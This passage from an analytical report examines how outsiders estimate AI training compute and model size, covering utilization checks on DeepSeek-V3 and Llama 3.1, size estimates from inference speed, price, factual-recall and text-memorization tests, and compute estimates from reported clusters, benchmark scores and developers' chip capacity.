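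The usual 30–50% utilization is therefore a poor assumption to use with an 8-bit peak. An estimate for V3 in the LessWrong thread *artemium's Shortform* assumes 40% of an 8-bit peak of 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second over 2.8 million chip-hours. This gives 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.7 times the 6ND count and 1.5 times the count with attention. The chip and the hours were right, and nearly all of the error came from the utilization. An analyst can avoid this error by using the speed a chip actually reached. For large runs on H100s and H800s, that has been around 400 trillion operations per second, whether the developer used 16-bit or mostly 8-bit arithmetic.

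### The same check on Llama 3.1

Meta's model card gives GPU-hours for three sizes of Llama 3.1, all trained on H100s. The table lists them alongside V3, with operations calculated as 6ND and utilization as a share of peak 16-bit throughput. For the two smaller Llama models, it uses 15 trillion tokens, the approximate figure Meta gives for the family.

| Model | GPU-hours | Operations | Implied utilization |
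|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 2.66 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10²³ | 14% |

Meta's own measurements for the largest model are higher than 35%, at 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips and 38% in the long-sequence stage. Lost time explains part of the gap, because Meta measured the chips while training was under way, whereas the GPU-hours probably include interruptions. Meta logged 466 interruptions in a 54-day period, of which 419 were unplanned, mostly because of faulty hardware. It says useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time.

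Attention may explain most of the rest of the gap. Nvidia's benchmark instructions for Llama 3.1 405B count 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% more than 6ND. Using that count raises the implied utilization from 35% to 38%. If a tenth of the training time was also lost, the figure rises to 42%, close to what Meta measured on 16,384 chips.

Meta's reported hours are better evidence than DeepSeek's because they leave room for lost time. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, the run would have needed 26.4 million chip-hours, and Meta reported 17% more. Meta's figure looks like a logged total rather than a calculated one, so it can be used to check the token count.

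The figures for the smaller models are harder to explain. An analyst who knew only the hours for the 8B model and assumed 40% utilization would estimate 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times the operation count. Attention accounts for little of the difference. The chips may have run less efficiently than assumed, the hours may include work outside pre-training, or Meta may have trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens. We can't tell which from the published numbers, so even official GPU-hours for a known chip can lead to an error near the limit of Epoch AI's best grade.

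It is also easy to use the wrong total. The model card's total of 39.3 million hours covers all three models, and dividing the 405B model's operations by it would put that model's utilization at 27%.

The comparison also shows that V3 needed so few GPU-hours because it has far fewer active parameters than Llama 3.1 405B. When DeepSeek released V3, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Llama had taken 11 times as many GPU-hours on a similar amount of data. The ratio of their operation counts is also close to 11, because each chip performed about 1.23 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour in both runs. DeepSeek's chips did no more arithmetic per hour than Meta's, despite the 8-bit format.

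### What the check can rule out

For V3, the check establishes that the reported size, data and hours fit together. Of the three, outsiders can confirm only the size independently.

Comparing the two methods would not reveal moderate misreporting. If V3 had really taken twice the reported hours, its true utilization would have been about 19% of the 16-bit peak, which is poor but possible, and the published figures would look as normal as they do now. A developer could also train on twice as many tokens in twice as many hours and then halve both numbers in its report, and the implied utilization would be the same.

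Large discrepancies are harder to hide. If pre-training V3 had really taken ten times the reported hours, with the model's size fixed, either DeepSeek's chips ran at about 4% of their 16-bit peak or the company trained the model on about 148 trillion tokens. Such slow training would be strange for engineers who have published detailed measurements of a much faster system, and 148 trillion tokens is about four times the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for Qwen3. Anyone claiming a discrepancy this large would need separate evidence, because the GPU-hours don't support it.

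Some of the doubt about V3 came from its test scores, which seemed too good for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3 70B used around twice as much compute and scored clearly worse. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better methods, since the Llama model lacks many of V3's design improvements, and suspects that DeepSeek's data was better too. This explanation is reasonable, but it concerns how much a model can learn from a given amount of compute and doesn't verify V3's token count.

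We also can't tell from the 2.788 million GPU-hours how much other training DeepSeek did, because they exclude it. Zhao and colleagues describe testing each new technique on small models before using it in V3. For 8-bit training, they ran comparisons on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters.

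## Estimating the size of a closed model from its answers, speed and price

The calculations so far need a parameter count, a token count or a record of chip-hours, and the maker of a closed model usually publishes none of these. Outsiders can still time the model's answers, look up its price and ask it questions. Each gives rough evidence of the model's size. A careful estimate may be off by a factor of two or three, and two methods can give estimates for the same model that differ by more than a factor of ten.

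### Speed and price

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read parameters from memory. The speed at which a model generates tokens therefore limits how many parameters it can be reading for each one. For example, a model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active, takes up 200 gigabytes in 8-bit form. Eight H100s together read about 26 terabytes per second, so reading all the parameters once takes about 7.6 milliseconds. If every token needs its own pass through the parameters, a user can receive at most about 130 tokens per second.

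But someone who measures that speed from outside can't infer that the model has 200 billion parameters. A model twice as large would run at the same speed on 16 chips, and so would a model half as large on eight chips if the developer stored it in 16-bit form.

Price narrows the range of possible model sizes, because extra chips cost money. But providers also process many users' requests together in a batch, so that reading the model from memory once produces a token for each request. Larger batches make each token cheaper but slow down each user's answer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off by searching over batch sizes and ways of dividing a model among chips to find the highest speed available at each cost per token.

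Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* summarizes the results. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, the best achievable speed falls roughly with the square root of the parameter count. Providers spread larger models over more chips, which shortens the reading time but adds delays while the chips coordinate. For an estimator, this means that errors in speed get squared:

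size of model A ÷ size of model B ≈ (speed of B ÷ speed of A)²

In speculative decoding, a common technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI finds that this can double the speed at no extra cost, so an analyst who didn't know that a provider used it could underestimate the model's size by a factor of four. Speed also grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so assuming chips with half the true bandwidth makes the size estimate about 37% too low.

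*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) gives the best-known estimates of this kind. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. The older GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. By the square rule, the speeds alone would make GPT-4o between a seventh and a third of the size of GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil instead calculated speed and cost for scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. He warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. It also assumes that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has never confirmed.

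Outsiders also don't know the profit margin. If a chip costs $3 an hour and output sells for $10 per million tokens, the chip has to produce 83 tokens per second across all its users to break even, ignoring what customers pay for input. If OpenAI kept 80% of the price as margin, each chip would have to produce about 420, which implies a very different model.

Erdil estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 400 billion parameters, but its speed and price alone would have allowed a model more than four times as large. Sonnet generated about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million. Erdil thought a provider with a very efficient setup and no profit might have been able to serve even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. He reached the lower figure by assuming a large markup and noting that Sonnet hardly slowed down on long inputs.

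Prices for open-weight models, whose sizes are public, confirm that price is only loosely related to size. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, a short 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that the price of the same model often varied tenfold between providers. Size was still a good predictor of price, but many closed models appeared to carry a substantial markup.

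For a mixture-of-experts model, a speed-based estimate falls somewhere between the active and total parameter counts, depending on a batch size that only the provider knows. When serving a single user, the chips read only the active parameters. In a batch, different tokens go to different experts, so the chips read more of the model. DeepSeek-V3 picks eight of 256 experts in each layer, so if it used them evenly, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 96% of them. The chips would then read nearly the whole model at each step, while doing arithmetic with only a small part of it for each token.

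### Recall of obscure facts

Another approach is to set aside the hardware and measure how much a model has memorized. A model can calculate the answer to an arithmetic problem, but to give the year a small town in Maine was founded, it must have stored that fact in its parameters. Experiments suggest that a parameter holds about two to four bits of factual knowledge.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) turned this into a test with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The questions range from the capital of Norway in the easiest tier to the country that contains Tadekho Hill in the hardest. Most of the difficult questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or are about a little-known computer scientist's specialty and one piece of their work. Li assigned questions to tiers using six reference models of increasing ability. For example, a question belongs to the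 fourth tier if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not, and to the seventh if none of the six does.

Li then fitted a line through the scores of 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The fit has an R² of 0.91, meaning that size on a logarithmic scale accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy. To estimate a closed model's size, an analyst solves the equation for size. GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the tiers, was 65.4%, which gives 10^((0.654 − 0.242) ÷ 0.159) billion, or about 390 billion, parameters.

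Accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size, so small changes in accuracy shift the size estimate a lot. Doubling a model's size adds less than five percentage points of accuracy, so each point gained or lost moves the estimate by about 16%. When Li left out each open-weight model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. The 90% interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so for GPT-4o it runs from about 120 billion to 1.2 trillion parameters.

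Those error rates probably make the method look more accurate than it is. Before fitting the line, Li removed models that refused an extreme number of questions or that post-training had damaged. Nobody outside the company that made a closed model can tell whether Li would have removed it.

Estimates for individual models of known size can be far off. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 was 642 billion parameters, close to the true 671 billion, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion, was 1.5 trillion. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and its estimate was 181 billion when it answered directly and 2.2 trillion when it could reason first. Hermes 3 and Hermes 4 are versions of Llama 3.1 405B that another developer, Nous Research, trained further, and their estimates were 22 billion and 58 billion.

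Ordinary test scores would be a worse guide to size because they improve even when models don't grow. At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month. Li estimated that factual recall rose by 0.13 points a month, which was not clearly different from zero. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), the main published criticism of the method, repeated that analysis with controls for developer and model family, and the result held.

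Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters, with an R² of 0.67 versus 0.41. This is plausible because different experts can store different facts even if each token uses only a few experts. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that these R² values exaggerate the difference, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters and a narrow range lowers R². In the first version of Li's data, the median prediction error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones.

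### How the scoring changed the answer

The first version of Li's paper, in April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread widely online. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the published code and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the answer key, often because several researchers or places shared a name. They also found that the code handled models' wrong answers differently from how the paper described.

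That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer to discourage guessing. Small models guess a lot on hard questions, so their scores in the upper tiers should have been negative. The paper described them that way, but the code replaced every negative tier score with zero. This raised the small models' averages and flattened the line relating accuracy to size, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model.

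Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC don't consider that figure reliable either. One reader of their post objected that dropping the zero floor was no more correct than keeping it, because the scoring rule is arbitrary and the fit to models of known size got worse. R² for that fit did fall, from 0.917 to 0.815.

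Li conceded most of the criticism in a reply under the post. He listed results for different penalties, with and without the floor, and with different sets of open-weight models. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He had picked the settings that best fit open-weight models, and wrote that for now the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

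The revised paper drops the penalty, so wrong answers and refusals both score zero and the floor no longer matters. It also removes 89 questions and reports ranges. Its new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li's reply gave 7.6 trillion using the same no-penalty scoring on the earlier data.

Dropping the penalty makes the method harder to manipulate but not clearly more accurate. Across the penalties in the revised paper, with the floor in place, R² stays between 0.91 and 0.94, but the estimate for GPT-4.1 varies from 1.2 to 2.2 trillion parameters and the one for Claude Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion. The two estimates move in opposite directions as the penalty changes, because GPT-4.1 guesses when it lacks an answer and Claude declines. So a good fit to open-weight models doesn't show which scoring to use for closed ones.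 The line is also fitted to very few models above one trillion parameters, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 is about three times the size of the largest of them.

### Memorized famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures how well models have memorized texts that appear in nearly every developer's training data. Each model is given fragments of *Hamlet*, the Bible or the US Constitution and has to supply the next word. Larger models get more of these words right.

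Nikolić used 37 famous texts and fragments of six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens, with 100 random positions for each combination. He asked each question in five wordings and counted the position as correct if any of them produced the right word. He also ran the test on four obscure recent texts to measure how well a model predicts words it probably hasn't memorized. For every text and length, he recorded the accuracy as measured and after subtracting the result for the obscure texts. This gives 444 numbers per model, which he calls its accuracy profile.

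He turned the profiles into sizes in two ways, using 19 open-weight models of 8 to 405 billion parameters, all of them dense, meaning that every token passes through all the parameters. One way reduces each profile to a single score, z, the weighted sum of the 444 numbers that varies most between models. He then fitted a curve:

parameters in billions ≈ 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

The curve's R² was 0.95, and when he left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the actual value. He therefore halves the curve's estimate and treats the result as a lower bound.

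The other way compares the unknown model with each of the 19 directly. For each of the 37 texts, Nikolić averages the difference in accuracy over the six lengths. If neither model were better, each average would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test flips the signs in many combinations and checks how often the total is as large as the real one. If that is rare enough, he concludes that the unknown model is larger. In comparisons among the 19 models, about 91% of such conclusions were correct. The size of the largest model that the unknown model beats is a second lower bound, and he reports the higher of the two bounds.

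Nikolić tested the bounds on 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models and reports that every bound was valid. Some were close to the true size and others were far below it, so no fixed multiplier converts a bound into a size. The bound for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has about 670 billion parameters, was 405 billion, while the bound for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion, was only 111 billion.

One of the 16 successes appears to be a mistake. Nikolić gives WizardLM-2 8x22B a size of 176 billion parameters, which is 8 × 22, and a bound of 151 billion. Microsoft made that model by further training Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, which Li lists at 141 billion. The total is less than 8 × 22 because the experts share the other parts of the network. With Li's figure, the bound is 7% too high, and the curve's estimate before halving, 302 billion, is more than twice the true size.

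The curve is also less reliable at the top than the cross-validation implies. The only two calibration models above 124 billion parameters are Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, which both started from Llama 3.1 405B. When Nikolić left one out, the fit still included the other. The direct comparison can never give a bound above 405 billion parameters, because no dense model in the set is larger.

### Estimates for the same closed models

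The table compares estimates from the two memory-based methods, in billions of parameters. The recall figures use Li's revised scoring, with reasoning switched off because Nikolić's method requires it. Where Li's main results omit the non-reasoning version of a model, the figure is calculated from that version's accuracy using the equation above.

| Model | Factual recall (90% interval) | Famous texts, before halving | Famous texts, lower bound |
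|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 390 (120–1,250) | 139 | 111 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2,200 (680–6,900) | 122 | 111 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 500 (160–1,600) | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,100 (330–3,400) | 163 | 111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 240 (76–770) | 144 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,300 (390–4,000) | 866 | 433 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 770 (240–2,500) | 563 | 405 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 (15–160) | 572 | 405 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78 (24–250) | 51 | 35 |
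| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 (9–88) | 99 | 49 |

GPT-4o is the only one of these models that Erdil also estimated from speed and price. His figure of 200 billion parameters, which could be off by a factor of two either way, is consistent with both of the other estimates. Together, they suggest a total between 120 and 400 billion. However, Li's test only weakly supports Erdil's reasoning. The same equation puts the original GPT-4 at about 620 billion, only 1.6 times the size of GPT-4o, whereas Erdil thought it was eight times larger. Each number could be off by a factor of three, so both ratios are possible.

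For most other models, the lower bounds are too loose to contradict Li's intervals, but the underlying estimates still differ widely. The size estimate for GPT-4.1 is 18 times larger from factual recall than from famous texts, and the one for GPT-4.1 mini is about 24 times larger. The methods also rank models differently. Li's method puts GPT-4.1 above Claude Opus 4.6, while Nikolić's puts Opus at seven times the size of GPT-4.1.

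Another memory test reverses Nikolić's ranking, which makes it hard to accept his interpretation that OpenAI stopped making its models larger while Anthropic and Google continued. OpenAI's training may have made its models worse at continuing famous books, or Anthropic's models may have scored lower on Li's questions because of refusals, or both.

### Refusals, training data and concealment

Claude Sonnet 4 is the one clear contradiction in the table, and refusals probably explain it. Its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.6% on Li's questions, which corresponds to about 1.1 trillion parameters. Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, which corresponds to 49 billion. But Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15%. Anthropic is much more likely to have made the newer model more cautious than to have cut its size by a factor of 22. Li therefore treats estimates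 for models that refuse a lot as lower bounds, and says that the drop in estimated size from 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8 isn't evidence that the models shrank.

Changing the penalty doesn't solve this. Li's first version penalized wrong answers, which favored models that refused, yet it estimated Claude Haiku 4.5 at less than half the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nikolić noticed this result and blamed the penalty for amplifying the effect of refusals. The revised version has no penalty and still estimates Haiku 4.5 at about a third of the size of 3.5 Haiku. Nikolić's own test, which asks for a single word and in one wording tells the model to guess if unsure, gives a larger estimate for Haiku 4.5 than for 3.5 Haiku.

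Differences in training data are harder to detect. The capacity argument sets only a very weak lower limit on a model's size. A founding year takes about nine bits to store, so at two bits per parameter, 1,400 such answers would fit into a few thousand parameters. Recall tracks size in practice because developers train on broadly similar web text, and larger models retain more of the rare facts in it. A developer who trains longer on reference material can get a small model to score like a large one, which may be what happened with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A recall estimate is therefore not a guaranteed lower bound on size, even for a model that refuses often.

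A commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post expected developers to devote less training to obscure facts and more to synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This shift may increasingly bias estimates in the other direction, because it would make new models look smaller than they are.

Nikolić tried to check that exposure to the famous texts is similar across developers. He ranked the 37 texts by how accurately each model continued them. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the four obscure texts, so mostly the same famous texts were easiest for each model. But this doesn't show that the amount of exposure was equal, because a developer that repeated all 37 texts ten times as often as its rivals would get the same ranking with higher accuracy throughout.

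A developer could also hide a model's size. Training a model to forget famous books, perhaps for copyright reasons, would lower its score on Nikolić's test, and he doesn't claim the method would still work. His lower bound would remain true but not be very informative. A model could also appear larger than it is. Li released his questions, so a later model may have seen the answers, and a model with hidden access to web search could look them up. Li argues that current models don't appear to do this, since none answers more than about 28% of the hardest tier, and says he could generate new questions in a few hours. Speed and price are even easier to disguise, because a provider can slow a model down or sell it at a loss.

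### From size to training compute

An analyst can't work out a model's training compute from its parameter count alone, even if the count is exact. Erdil gives the example of Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, which are the same size. Meta trained the first on about 2 trillion tokens and the second on about 15 trillion, so by the 6ND rule the first took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP and the second took 6.3 × 10²⁴, or 7.5 times as much.

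For a closed mixture-of-experts model, the analyst also lacks the active parameter count, since recall mostly reflects the total. Suppose GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters. If it uses all of them for each token and OpenAI trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the number Alibaba reported for Qwen3, pre-training took 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it uses the same share as DeepSeek-V3, about 5.5%, and OpenAI trained it on 10 trillion tokens, pre-training took 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The two results differ by a factor of 65, before allowing for any error in the size. Erdil also thinks OpenAI probably distilled GPT-4o from a larger model, whose training compute neither figure includes.

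## Estimating compute when no training figures are published

For most leading closed models, an analyst has neither a token count nor official chip-hours. The analyst can instead use press reports and satellite images that point to a cluster and training dates, the model's test scores, and the developer's total computing capacity. A known cluster and dates can give an estimate within a factor of two or three. Test scores can be almost as accurate for ordinary models but are much less reliable for recent ones. Total capacity gives only an upper limit.

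### Reported clusters and training dates

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, but the hardware formula still works if someone else supplies the chips and the dates. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second. Taking 95 days and assuming 33% utilization:

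25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on reports of the hardware and training duration. Varying the duration from 90 to 100 days and utilization from 30% to 50% gives 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the estimate is accurate to within a factor of two if the reports are right. Because the reports are secondhand, Epoch AI still grades the estimate "speculative", its least certain category.

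A statement by another developer seems to support the figure. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, and it had earlier reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 because it scored better. That would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more. But Inflection was also an outsider and may have relied on the same leak, and a better score doesn't prove that a model used more compute.

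Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster that trained GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, and the length of the training run. It thought the cluster was at a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and used satellite images and another group's estimate to put its size at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It thought training probably ran from May to September 2024 and allowed for 90 to 165 days. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations per second, as in other large H100 runs, training used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP (40,000 chips for 90 days) and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP (100,000 chips for 165 days). Epoch AI's table of notable models lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

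Sometimes a developer reveals only roughly what a model cost. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours, or 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same speed. Epoch AI's range for the model is 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The range is wide partly because "a few tens of millions" could mean $20 million or $80 million.

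### Reading compute from test scores

Within one family of models, benchmark scores rise fairly predictably with training compute. Across families the relationship is looser, but it is strong enough for a model's scores to say something about its compute. Epoch AI uses this procedure:

1. Collect models with known training compute, and their scores on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, that relates score to compute.
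3. Find the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute. The estimate is the median across benchmarks.
4. Leave out some of the known scores or models, repeat the fit and see how far the estimates move.
5. Combine the result with anything known about the developer's hardware.

A simple sigmoid has the form:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. Solving for x gives:

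x = m + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ k

Suppose a benchmark has an m of 24.5 and a k of 2. A model that scores 70% has an x of 24.92, or about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding two percentage points to a model's score raises the compute estimate by only 10% if the score was 50%, but by 84% if it was 95%, so a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved is almost useless for estimating their compute.

Epoch AI tested the method's accuracy by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute from the remaining models. For the last three rows, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

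| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
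| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is good for a method that needs no information about the training run. But the models tested are all open-weight, and analysts mostly need the method for closed models, whose developers may train them differently.

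Evidence about hardware, where it exists, helps in estimating compute. Epoch AI's figure for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, combines the model's scores with what is known about its chips. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores alone gave 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 400 trillion operations per second, that is about 25 million H100-hours, which would cost $50 million at $2 an hour. This fits a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

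### Why scores can mislead

Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute of a newer one. It would have overestimated the compute of DeepSeek-V3, which outscored Llama 3 70B on about half the compute. Epoch AI limits the problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro from scores because the model came out later than the others it had estimated. It leaves out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores may come partly from the extra computing they do while answering.

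Distillation also makes the estimate too high, because a distilled model can score better than its own training compute would suggest. The estimate then partly reflects the teacher's compute. Amodei said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which removes this concern for that model, but developers seldom make such statements.

A developer can also train a model on material that resembles the benchmarks, which raises its scores with little extra compute. Taking the median over many benchmarks limits the resulting error in the estimate if the developer did this for a few of them, but not if it did so for most.

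These biases depend on how the unknown model compares with the reference models. If the reference models were distilled or tuned to the same degree, much of the bias cancels out. If the unknown model is less efficient than the reference models, the estimate will be too low, which may have happened with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP puts it at 6.4 × 10²⁵, among the models estimated from scores. That is less than a third of the 2.1 × 10²⁶ in the other table. For the lower figure to be right, OpenAI would have had to use 40,000 chips for 90 days at only 21% utilization. The model's scores were probably poor for its compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he thinks OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

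Compute figures estimated from benchmark scores are unsuitable for studying how scores depend on compute. Epoch AI lists both Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it calculated Llama's figure from parameters and tokens and GPT-4o's from benchmark scores. On a chart of scores against compute, GPT-4o would therefore fall near the fitted curve however much compute OpenAI had used. Enough points like that would make compute look like a better predictor of scores than it is. They would also hide gains in efficiency, because a developer that got the same scores with half the compute would appear to have used the full amount. Epoch AI records how it made each estimate so that researchers can filter these out.

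### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5, and it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, so ranking the two models' training compute by their scores would probably give the wrong order.

A change in post-training explains this. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with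 $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training. The estimate comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but post-training at that scale needs a lot of good training data and many experiments, which take more time and compute on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic in coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time it had. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

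This account of OpenAI's choices is inferred from outside the company, and Epoch AI gives no operation count for GPT-5. The claim also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. If a larger model generated synthetic data for GPT-5, counting that model's training could also change which of the two used more compute.

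Extrapolating from the growth of the largest training runs would also have given wrong estimates. Their compute was growing about fivefold a year, or 56-fold over two and a half years. Yet most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The developers with the largest runs did not always have the best models.

### Total computing capacity as a ceiling

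A developer can't use more compute than it has available. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers had, including rented chips and chips allocated by a parent company. It measures this compute in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing each chip's advertised 8-bit speed by that of an H100.

The OpenAI estimate starts from the power capacity of the company's data centers, which OpenAI disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows for rounding, errors in OpenAI's figure and a 10% chance that the figure includes power for cooling and other building needs. Its median estimate for the computing equipment at the end of 2025 is 1.95 gigawatts.

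Epoch AI then has to guess which chips used this power. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier, which allows time for installation. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so 1,950 megawatts would power 1.34 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts per chip but counts as 2.53 H100s. The assumed mix gives a total of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

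As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by the rental price of chips, after adjusting for growth during the year, and got 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, with estimates of 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

Estimates for the other developers rest on weaker evidence. The estimate of 1.19 million for Anthropic comes mainly from a memo about the company that its rival OpenAI sent to investors. The estimate of 1.58 million for Google DeepMind has a wide interval, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how much of its hardware DeepMind uses.

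If OpenAI had used all 1.74 million H100-equivalents for one training run, at 400 trillion operations per second each, they would have performed 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, 26 times the cluster-based estimate for GPT-4.5. The real limit is lower because only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final runs took 10–23% of that half, the range of spending shares that Denain and Wu found at three companies, all of OpenAI's final runs in those 90 days would total 3–6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a guess based on past spending shares, and a company could put far more compute into one model.

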